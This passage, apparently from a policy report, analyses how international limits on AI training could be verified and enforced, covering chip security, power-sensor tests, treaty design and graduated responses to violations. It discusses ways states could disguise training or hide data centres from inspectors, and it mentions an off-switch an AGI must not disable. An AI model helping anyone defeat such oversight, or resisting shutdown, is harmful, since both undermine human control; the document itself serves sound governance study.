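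A ban on certain uses, such as designing weapons, is the hardest rule to check. The evidence is in what people ask a model and what it answers, which are among the most private records a company holds. A harmful use may also need very few chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their study to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and concede that a frontier model might be dangerous on a smaller scale. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of serious effort. Data centre inspections would reveal little about whether a government was keeping the promise that Biden and Xi made on nuclear weapons, because the evidence is in military command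 posts.

### Six layers of checks

The study by Baker and colleagues is a working paper from RAND that draws on interviews with 18 experts and has not gone through formal peer review. It divides the inspectors' task into establishing four things:

- The party really did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the rule.
- The party's declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The party has no hidden data centres or large collections of chips.

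A party that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, inspections should be judged by the 20% rate, because a cheater would use a hidden centre.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could in principle establish all four things without the other layers.

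| Layer | What it observes | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data on the chip | Models and data, if the security fails | Some features on sale, but probably not secure against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips | Models and users' data, if anyone can read the recordings | Mostly designs |
| Physical sensors, with re-running of declared work | Electric current or heat, and samples of the work | The level of activity, and the sampled work | Laboratory tests on single chips |
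| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Whatever employees choose to disclose | Possible with little preparation |
| Interviews | How employees answer questions | Anything they let slip | Possible with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Messages, computers and human sources | Potentially anything | In use already |

Security features inside the chips give the most direct evidence of what the chips are used for. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording which code and data produced a model. But inspectors would depend on chips that the inspected party operates and that may come from a company they distrust. According to Intel, 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware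 flaw, so a serious one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps are separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. To capture all of that traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. A simpler option is to monitor only the data entering and leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for this. A device computes a fingerprint of all the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The operator keeps the original data and must produce them in a protected facility if the inspectors ask.

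Inspectors would not have to check everything. If a party misreports a share *f* of its records and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a party that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send out the results of hidden work, but could not directly prevent the work. Guards would also have to make sure that the building had no other connections.

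Physical sensors can indicate how hard chips are working, but not whether they did the declared work. Inspectors would therefore also rerun random samples of that work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match and the declared work explains the electricity used, the chips can have done little undeclared work. The most precise version requires making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip.

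The last three layers rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. Employees could meet inspectors regularly in private and receive rewards for reporting violations. Interviewers could look for contradictions between people's answers. Intelligence agencies need no cooperation from the other side, and a country with weak agencies could count on the United States and China to watch each other.

Relying on insiders to report violations works better when more people know about them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4. If 287 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. Real employees do not decide independently, and a government can choose loyal ones. If AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

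The layers also support each other. Someone who tampered with a chip or a sensor would probably need help, which creates more potential informants. A data centre that satellites cannot recognise still needs builders and suppliers, who could report it. Sensors can show that a declared site was busier than its operator claimed, so interviewers know what to ask about.

### What tests in 2026 found

Researchers have begun to test sensors on real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training models, running finished models and doing other computing. Their software told these three uses apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

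They then recorded training disguised in four ways. For three of the disguises, the software detected at least 99% of the training, even without having seen examples of that disguise. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a rule that checked for a telltale feature of training. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful cheat would lose much of its advantage.

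*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) achieved similar accuracy using measurements that chips take of their own activity. Gargiulo and Kulp object that the operator's software reads those measurements and could falsify them, so they use a probe that the inspectors own.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work on the same type of chip and had software flag anything unlike it, rather than teaching the software to recognise training. Inspectors would then not have to foresee every way of disguising training. The software caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the recording of permitted work was dishonest or incomplete, the software could miss hidden training without any sign that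 something was wrong. Inspectors can expose some of these failures by checking that the software reacts to training they already know about.

A result from one chip may not hold for a data centre. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the observed rate held for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before reacting to any.

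The results are worse for measuring how much computing took place, because chips can use the same electricity for quite different amounts of work. From measurements of A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power meter could fail to rule out hidden computing equal to at most 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure exceeds 100% because some formats run faster than the declared one. A schedule they actually ran hid at least 41%. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

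For the country with 500,000 A100s, 5.9% is up to 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough for almost three forbidden runs. For a country with 50,000, it is 2.9 × 10²⁵, well under the cap. The same equipment could therefore be good enough to check a middle power but not the United States or China.

These studies are consistent with each other if training is easier to recognise than to measure. If so, an agreement that banned all training in certain data centres would be easier to check than one that allowed training up to a limit.

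### Sending people instead of waiting for technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They examine three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and checking that safety test results are genuine.

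Access helps most with locating chips. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. A more technical method would have each chip answer signals from servers in known places. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can increasingly train a model across many small sites.

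To rule out a large training run, inspectors could restrict the connections between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that joint training requires. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to any code. Another option is a secure processor beside each chip that compares the chip's memory contents with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

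Access helps least with the third goal, because inspecting a rack of chips doesn't show how a model performs. Both sides would have to agree on test software and run it where neither could interfere. But the science of testing AI is at an early stage, and a poor test could give false reassurance even if nobody tampered with it.

Relying on inspectors' access instead of technology makes the problem more political. Even assuming that governments strongly want an agreement, Scher and Thiergart think most of their methods need years of research. Inspectors who count chips also learn where the chips are, and the risk that this information could be used in an attack has been a greater concern since the 2025 attacks on Iranian sites under inspection. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same risk.

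### What an alarm would mean

If three layers each catch half of all violations and fail independently, 12.5% of violations escape all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so together the layers catch 87.5%.

Layers of verification catch fewer violations together if they fail for the same reason. Suppose that 30% of violations escape every layer because a few trusted officials control everything the inspectors see. Each layer can still catch half of all violations by catching five in seven of the other 70%, but the three together catch only 68%. If all three always missed the same violations, together they would catch only half, the same as one layer.

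Better detection lowers the trust that an agreement needs. In the earlier trust dilemma, a state that held back while its rival raced received −10, or −2 if it discovered the cheating early. The table shows how the chance of early discovery affects the state's average payoff and the probability of restraint it would need to expect from its rival.

| Chance of early discovery | Average payoff when cheated | Trust needed |
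|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 71% |
| 50% | −6 | 60% |
| 68% | −4.5 | 53% |
| 87.5% | −3 | 43% |

Alarms can also be wrong. Suppose that 5% of parties violate the agreement, the checks catch 87.5% of them, and 5% of honest parties trigger an alarm. In 1,000 inspections, about 44 of the 50 violators and 48 of the 950 honest parties would trigger one. An alarm would therefore be right only 48% of the time, so it should lead to an inquiry rather than a punishment. If a separate inquiry then confirmed 90% of real violations and wrongly confirmed 5% of false alarms, a confirmed alarm would be right 94% of the time. When there is no alarm, the chance of a violation falls from 5% to 0.7%.

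Adding layers can make false alarms more common. The next table assumes three independent layers, each of which catches half of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest parties. It also assumes that 5% of parties cheat.

| Layers needed for an alarm | Violations caught | Honest parties flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 87.5% | 14% | 24% |
| Any two | 50% | 0.7% | 78% |
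| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% | 98% |

Inspectors could use the first row to decide when to ask questions and the second to decide when to demand more access. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation, in which inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific concern, then use more intrusive checks for a limited purpose, and only later demand that a group of chips temporarily stop running. An honest government can tolerate frequent questions if they do not amount to accusations.

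### Protecting secrets on both sides

Inspectors who see enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also learn how to build a better model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a method might be reasonable for information on road traffic but impractical for state secrets. Inspectors also have to keep some information from developers, such as the questions in their tests for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass without making it safer.

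The simplest remedy is for the parties to agree in advance which rooms inspectors may enter, which questions they may ask, what equipment they may bring and who accompanies them. Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar rules for decades. But inspectors will still remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do some of the inspecting, because their operators could erase their memory afterwards, though nobody knows when such systems will be reliable enough.

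Neutral inspectors have less reason to steal a company's methods than a rival government's employees do. But a neutral body would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence agencies. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

Both sides can also build equipment that neither has to trust without checking. They could use the same simple design for every sensor, watch the manufacturing, and take apart a random sample. The inspectors could supply and guard the computers that examine secret material, while the inspected party controlled everything that left the building. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive splitter sends the inspectors a copy of the light in the optical cable, so the operator can see exactly what they receive.

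Publishing the designs would let outside experts find their flaws, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also guide people who want to evade it. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties might publish some methods and keep others confidential, so that a party that cheats could not be sure it had countered them all.

The most ambitious remedy is a proof that reveals only the answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes one way to do this:

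1. While the operator's chips work, equipment that the inspectors trust records fingerprints of the code, data and results.
2. Later, the operator brings the original material to a neutral data centre that both sides guard.
3. Computers there check that the material matches the fingerprints, so the operator cannot substitute something harmless.
4. They run a test that the parties have agreed on, such as whether a training run stayed under the cap.
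5. Only the result leaves the building.

Harack reports that the British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated part of this idea. Each could inspect the code before it ran, and the code then processed private data from several organisations without revealing any organisation's data to the others. They used confidential computing, a commercial feature of recent chips that protects data during processing.

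Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. Inspectors could place a training run in one of 1,024 size ranges by asking ten successive questions about whether it had exceeded a given size. They would then know how close the developer was to the cap, which might tempt a rival to speed up. The parties would therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as their content.

### Are the tools good enough?

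Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to begin checking commercial AI now, though he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data centres in general today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train models across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret purposes.

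Success in other fields only partly indicates whether compliance can be checked without revealing secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws useful lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons inspections and from financial regulation, but describes each comparison as significantly limited. Financial regulators, for example, work through banks, whereas some organisations run AI chips on their own premises without any intermediary.

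Baker and colleagues are more cautious than Harack. They outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research has advanced a good deal. This research has received little funding. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, and between $2 million and $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware methods more broadly.

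David Sacks and the R Street Institute are therefore right that nobody could verify a precise cap on training today. Their objection is less convincing as a prediction, because the 2026 tests found that training leaves recognisable physical traces even when someone tries to disguise it. A trial in a working data centre, with an independent team trying to defeat the checks, would provide better evidence.

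Even five years is too long if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Governments would then have to rely on chip counts, cameras, interviews, whistleblowers and their own spies. These methods suit broad rules, such as a ban on new large data centres or on any training in existing ones. Broad rules are easier to check but also stop a good deal of harmless work, so governments would give up more of AI's benefits than if the technology were ready.

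If there is more time, better equipment could support narrower rules. But as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach the same capability, so a violation that now requires a huge data centre may later be small enough to fall within the inspectors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given level of capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems closely enough that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

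## Setting up the institution and responding to violations

Inspectors can discover violations, but other people have to write the rules, pay the inspectors and decide how to respond to their findings. Proposals for an institution to do this differ mainly in its purpose. Some would stop anyone from building superintelligence, some would license its development, and one would have a group of countries build it together.

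The oldest model is the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported a similar agency for AI in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty on common goals, to which governments would add protocols on particular subjects. The first protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk to the world. Governments could regulate the lowest tier as they liked. Developers of second-tier systems would need a licence that met common standards, and only an international laboratory could build third-tier systems. Nobody could build fourth-tier systems until better safeguards existed.

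*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a stricter agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that could make AI much more capable. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, instead proposes that a coalition of democracies jointly build AGI and later superintelligence. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

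Middle powers could also act without the leading states by allowing only AI that meets their safety rules into their markets. The last column of the table outlines a simple version.

| | Nuclear-style agency | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All states | A core group, later everyone | The United States and China, then others | Nine founders, then others | Any willing middle power |
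| Legal form | Treaty, with an inspection agreement for each state | Treaty with protocols | One binding agreement | Treaty | Matched national laws |
| Votes | A board, mostly by majority | Left open | A veto for each council member | Weighted by investment | One each |
| Money | Contributions from all members | Left open | Contributions from council members | Members' investments | National budgets |
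| Changing limits | Decisions by the board or new agreements | A council, advised by scientists | The agency's head, for 30 days, then the council | Votes of the members | National regulators |
| What members gain | Help with civilian uses | Access to AI and a share of its income | Supervised use of AI chips | Shares, access and trade | Entry to a large market |

### A core group or everyone

A pact between the United States and China would be quicker to reach than a universal one, but would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft therefore starts with these two governments and uses access to chips, promises of security and, if necessary, sanctions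 to bring in other countries. Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The other members would have little say. Anyone who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless the agency had made an exception for that kind of work. The two governments could also amend the agreement at any time without the consent of other members, such as India or Brazil if they joined. The draft allows the council to grow but leaves new seats to negotiation.

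Forethought would start the project with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. China could join later, but Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. This group would be easier to form because its members mostly trust each other, but it would do little for trust between rivals. Forethought also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The Chinese government would probably see this as the race it had feared, and Forethought lists racing and conflict among the risks of leaving China out.

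A coalition of middle powers could act without waiting for the United States or China, but both could put pressure on it. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, points out that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop their taxes on digital services. It recommends regional coalitions because a large group is harder to intimidate than a single country, and cites the AI Act, which the European Union adopted despite American opposition. A coalition can influence what a company sells abroad by controlling access to its markets, but this has much less effect on a model that the company uses only in its own laboratory, where an AGI would probably appear first.

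### Treaty, executive agreement or matched laws

In the United States a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always defeat one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. It could easily also reject an AGI treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

A president can also make an executive agreement on his own authority, or ask both houses of Congress to approve one by ordinary majorities, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. An agreement made by the president alone would be enough for an incident channel between governments, but it would be a weak basis for a cap on training. It would not by itself give officials a new power to stop a private company, and a developer ordered to stop could challenge the order in court.

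Matched national laws would solve this problem. Congress and China's legislature could each pass a law setting the same cap, to take effect only when the other country's law did. The American law would bind companies directly and would not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though it would probably need 60 senators to end debate. The main weakness of this approach is that either country could later repeal or reinterpret its law. Americans would also doubt that a published Chinese law would restrain the army or the Communist Party.

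Ratification makes a treaty harder to join but not much harder to leave. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote. If Congress also put an AGI treaty's cap into an ordinary law, that law would stay in force until Congress repealed it, so a president who left the treaty might still have to enforce the cap against American companies.

Scher and colleagues expect that governments would divide their draft among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. They point out that the 1991 START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Governments could save time by choosing the quickest adequate legal form for each part. They could set up the channel by executive agreement, impose duties on companies through matching laws, and leave the rights of foreign inspectors and the powers of a council for a treaty.

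### Who decides

Giving each member one vote would make the institution more acceptable to countries without frontier developers. But those countries could then outvote the few states that have the chips and impose limits on them, so those states would probably refuse to join. Giving the leading states vetoes would avoid this, but it would also let any one of them block any decision.

Weighted voting lies between the two, though the weights can be misleading. Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. It would reserve 10% for countries that agree not to train frontier models and offer the remaining 23% to later investors. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of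 two-thirds of the founders.

Companies could buy some of the 23% but would not get votes. If they bought all of it, and non-voting shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. Only the requirement that six of the nine founders agree would still restrain it. Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which the United States began with about 61% of the votes and later accepted a smaller share.

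The voting rule could also depend on whether a change tightens or loosens a limit. A simple majority might be enough to tighten a limit for six months, while loosening it would need the consent of every state with a large share of the world's AI chips. This would protect members from one government that wanted to speed up, but a majority could abuse it to hold back the leading state. An expiry date on each temporary limit would reduce that danger.

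### Staff, money and the power of the agency

Scher and colleagues propose that the council appoint the agency's director-general for four years, renewable once, and be able to dismiss the director at any time. Only council members would pay for the agency. If the United States and China were the only two, either could cripple it by withholding its contribution. A reserve fund covering two years of inspections would weaken that threat, and small contributions from every member country would give other countries a reason to demand a say.

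The people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. An agency that hired only from those companies might see the industry's problems the way industry employees do, and inspectors who hoped to return to a developer would have reason to avoid offending it. The agency could require its staff to wait several years before taking such jobs, and pay them enough to make the wait bearable. It should also avoid relying on licence fees or a tax on AI use, because its income would then rise with the activity it was supposed to limit.

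Forethought's project is more vulnerable to capture because it would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AGI. Those companies would know more about the system than the governments directing them. If there were only one contractor, the governments could not easily replace it.

An agency strong enough to stop an AI race could also misuse its power. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency could keep a list of permitted AI methods, and the council could gain the power to switch off chips remotely. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That risk is a reason to accept some central power, but it does not justify every power in the draft. For example, tracking researchers threatens ordinary freedoms more than counting chips does.

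Cass-Beggs and colleagues divide the work among a political council, a scientific commission, an inspection agency, a laboratory and a body that settles disputes. The division is useful because no one group of officials would set a limit, judge whether someone had broken it and run a project exempt from it. But only their laboratory would be allowed to train the most powerful permitted systems, so whoever controlled it could gain an advantage over every government. Forethought tries to prevent this by spreading data centres among the founders, giving every founder access to off-switches, and dividing the encrypted model weights so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders cooperated.

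### Limits that lose their force

A fixed cap on training becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

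Their draft lets the director-general tighten limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Any council member can veto it, so a government that wanted the old limit back would only have to wait a month.

The parties could reverse this rule so that the cap fell by two-thirds every year unless the council voted to keep it. Delay would then lead to a stricter cap. But the cuts could not continue for long, because inspectors would have to monitor machines that ordinary businesses and universities own. Scher and colleagues would exempt from monitoring groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After five years the cap would be about 4 × 10²¹ operations. At full speed, a group of 16 chips would need two years to reach today's proposed cap but only three days to reach the lower one.

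The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and chips, although its authors say they dislike doing so. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most relevant work, which might make a ban enforceable. Enforcers would still have to distinguish forbidden improvements from permitted work on medicine, robots or safety, even though the same discovery could help with all of them.

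Cass-Beggs and colleagues would tie the rules to risk instead of computing power, because a risk threshold would not need the same constant correction. They compare this with nuclear plants, where the usual standard is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage each year. Nuclear engineers can estimate that chance from long experience with reactors, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a new AI system. The scientific commission would therefore have to rely on tests and on measures such as training compute. The authors recommend using the most cautious credible estimate, which would at least give developers a reason to pay for better ways of estimating risk.

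### What members would receive

Governments need a reason to join besides fear. A yearly benefit is easier to suspend after a violation than a single payment. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could buy AI chips from one another or run large groups of them, under supervision. This access is valuable to a country that imports its chips, less valuable to China, which can make some of its own, and worth almost nothing to a country without a data centre.

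Forethought offers more to countries that stay outside the project but stop training frontier models. They would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the reserved 10% of the equity, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. These shares would pay nothing unless the project made money. They would probably not come with a board seat either, since seats go to countries that account for more than 1% of the investment.

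Access to a model does not help people who cannot connect to it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 91% in Europe. A serious offer of access to poorer countries would have to include networks, electricity and training. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue that governments and companies are more likely to honour a promise to share AI's profits if they make it before anyone knows who will earn them. Under one existing proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to donate profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output.

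Whatever the benefit, it gives a state a reason to comply only if cheating would cost the state its share.

### What a survey of experts preferred

The largest published survey on these choices is The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). It ran for six weeks in late 2023 and, according to the organization's website, included 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries. Participants rated possible rules and five governance models, and could read each other's comments and change their own answers until the deadline.

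The next table shows how many participants rated each model's likely effectiveness as high or very high, and how many rated it as low or very low. The rest gave the model about even chances.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 20% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with other UN bodies in supporting roles | 46% | 24% |
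| AGI that no one owns, emerging from many developers | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

These percentages come from the published counts. The report gives 51% and 47% for the first two models because it adds rounded figures. No model had clear majority support. An AGI with no owner had almost as much support as a UN agency, so participants did not even agree that an institution should be in charge. Supervised computing centres would do the most to enforce a cap but also met the most scepticism.

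The participants also rated individual rules from 1 to 10. The table lists some of the rules most relevant to an agreement, with the share of participants who rated each one 9 or 10.

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch | 75% |
| The UN agency can deter AGI arms races | 66% |
| Developers prove safety before getting a licence | 57% |
| Authorised outsiders carry out unscheduled inspections | 47% |
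| The UN agency can examine an AGI's code at random | 40% |
| The agency can intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |

Participants supported preventing an arms race more strongly than most of the powers an agency would need to prevent one. The questions covered only non-military AGI, so the answers do not show what participants would accept for military AGI. In the comments, one participant warned that compulsory registration would drive developers into secrecy, and suggested offering early access to advanced chips to those who volunteered to be monitored.

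The sample cannot represent the world or even AI experts. According to the report, 338 people signed in, 229 answered at least one question, and 179 to 190 rated each model. The Millennium Project recruited them through its own branches and contacts. About 39% were from Europe and only 3% from Africa, and 76% of those who stated their gender were men. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the order of the five models means little. The answers also predate the agent break-ins and summit promises of 2026.

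Still, the work has had some influence. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked the project's Jerome Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue.

### From a question to collective measures

If a data centre uses more electricity than its declared work can explain, the institution should first ask why and then respond more harshly in steps, since it may be a false alarm.

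1. **Query.** The member that has the concern asks for an explanation and tells the agency. Scher and colleagues would require an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within 5 days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.
2. **Consultation.** Technical experts from both sides compare their records in private with the agency's staff. The suspected member preserves its logs and leaves the chips where they are.
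3. **Special inspection.** If doubts remain, inspectors visit the site, interview its staff and rerun samples of its work.
4. **Suspension of benefits.** If the agency confirms a violation, or the member refuses the inspection, the member loses new chips, payments and votes until it cooperates.
5. **Collective measures.** The other members restrict trade, freeze assets or take the case to the UN Security Council.
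6. **Withdrawal.** Either the violator leaves, or the others stop treating the agreement as binding towards it.

Deadlines measured in days would be too slow for the largest sites. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours, long before the first reply was due. A hidden group of 1,000 would need 29 days. The query procedure therefore suits hidden sites of modest size. At the largest declared sites, inspectors would need to be present all the time, with the right to demand an immediate halt while the experts talk.

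Who approves a special inspection could determine whether one ever happens. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves approval to the council, which generally decides by consensus. The United States or China could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes against it. For a council with only two members, the equivalent rule would be that an inspection goes ahead unless both object.

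Suspending benefits and votes would put pressure on most countries but very little on the United States, which has most of the chips. If the United States broke the agreement, China's main peaceful response would be to suspend some of its own obligations. The agreement could keep this from becoming a full race by limiting the response to the size of the violation. If one side had done 10²⁵ forbidden training operations, the other could do the same number under inspection, and both would then return to the cap. This would be unattractive to anyone who fears the training itself, but better than losing the agreement over one breach.

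### How large a penalty would have to be

Another proposal is to punish defectors by more than they gain. The necessary penalty also depends on how often the agency catches cheats and how often it punishes honest members by mistake. Let *a* be a member's payoff from complying and *b* its payoff from cheating while others comply, as before. If the agency punishes a cheat with probability *q*, and an honest member with probability *e*, a penalty *F* deters cheating when

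*a* − *eF* > *b* − *qF*, or *F* > (*b* − *a*) / (*q* − *e*).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, *a* was 10 and *b* was 12, so a state gained 2 by cheating. The table compares that with a gain of 90, for a state that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage. The first method is to punish any member flagged by an alarm that catches half of all cheaters but also flags 5% of honest members. The second is to punish only after the layered checks and follow-up inquiry described earlier, which together would confirm 79% of violations and wrongly condemn 0.25% of honest members.

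| Gain from cheating | Basis for punishment | Penalty needed | Average cost to an honest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alarm alone | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Checks and inquiry | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 90 | Alarm alone | 200 | 10 |
| 90 | Checks and inquiry | 115 | 0.3 |

In the third row, an honest member can expect to lose 10 to wrongful punishment, which is everything it gains from the agreement, so it would do better not to join. A careful inquiry solves that problem, but a penalty of 115 may be impossible to impose. Sanctions can only take away the trade and money that a country has, and a state that had already built a controllable superintelligence might be able to ignore them.

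Punishment can therefore deter moderate violations better than it can deter an all-out attempt to win. The other members need to stop such a project before it finishes, or convince the violator that it is likely to lose control of what it builds. The other members must also be willing to impose the penalties. A government that depended on the violator's AI services might prefer to accept a weak excuse.

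### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to stop such a project without an institution. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if these failed, attack data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the great powers' situation.

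Deterrence through the threat of sabotage does not require ratification, shared values or foreign inspectors. It changes the same payoffs that an agreement would, because a state gains less by racing if it expects sabotage and loses less by holding back if it can sabotage its rival.

But the threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and both understand which activities would provoke an attack. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a new algorithm. Without an agreed limit, one government might consider a training run routine while its rival sees it as a bid for dominance. The threat also gives states a reason to hide their projects, bury them or scatter them among many sites. It cannot undo a theft or recall a model that someone has already copied.

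Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. If Rendall and colleagues are right that leaders would hesitate to attack, a racing state might not believe the threat. If they are wrong, a false alarm could be disastrous. Questions and inspections take longer, but they let both sides correct a mistake before anyone has damaged anything.

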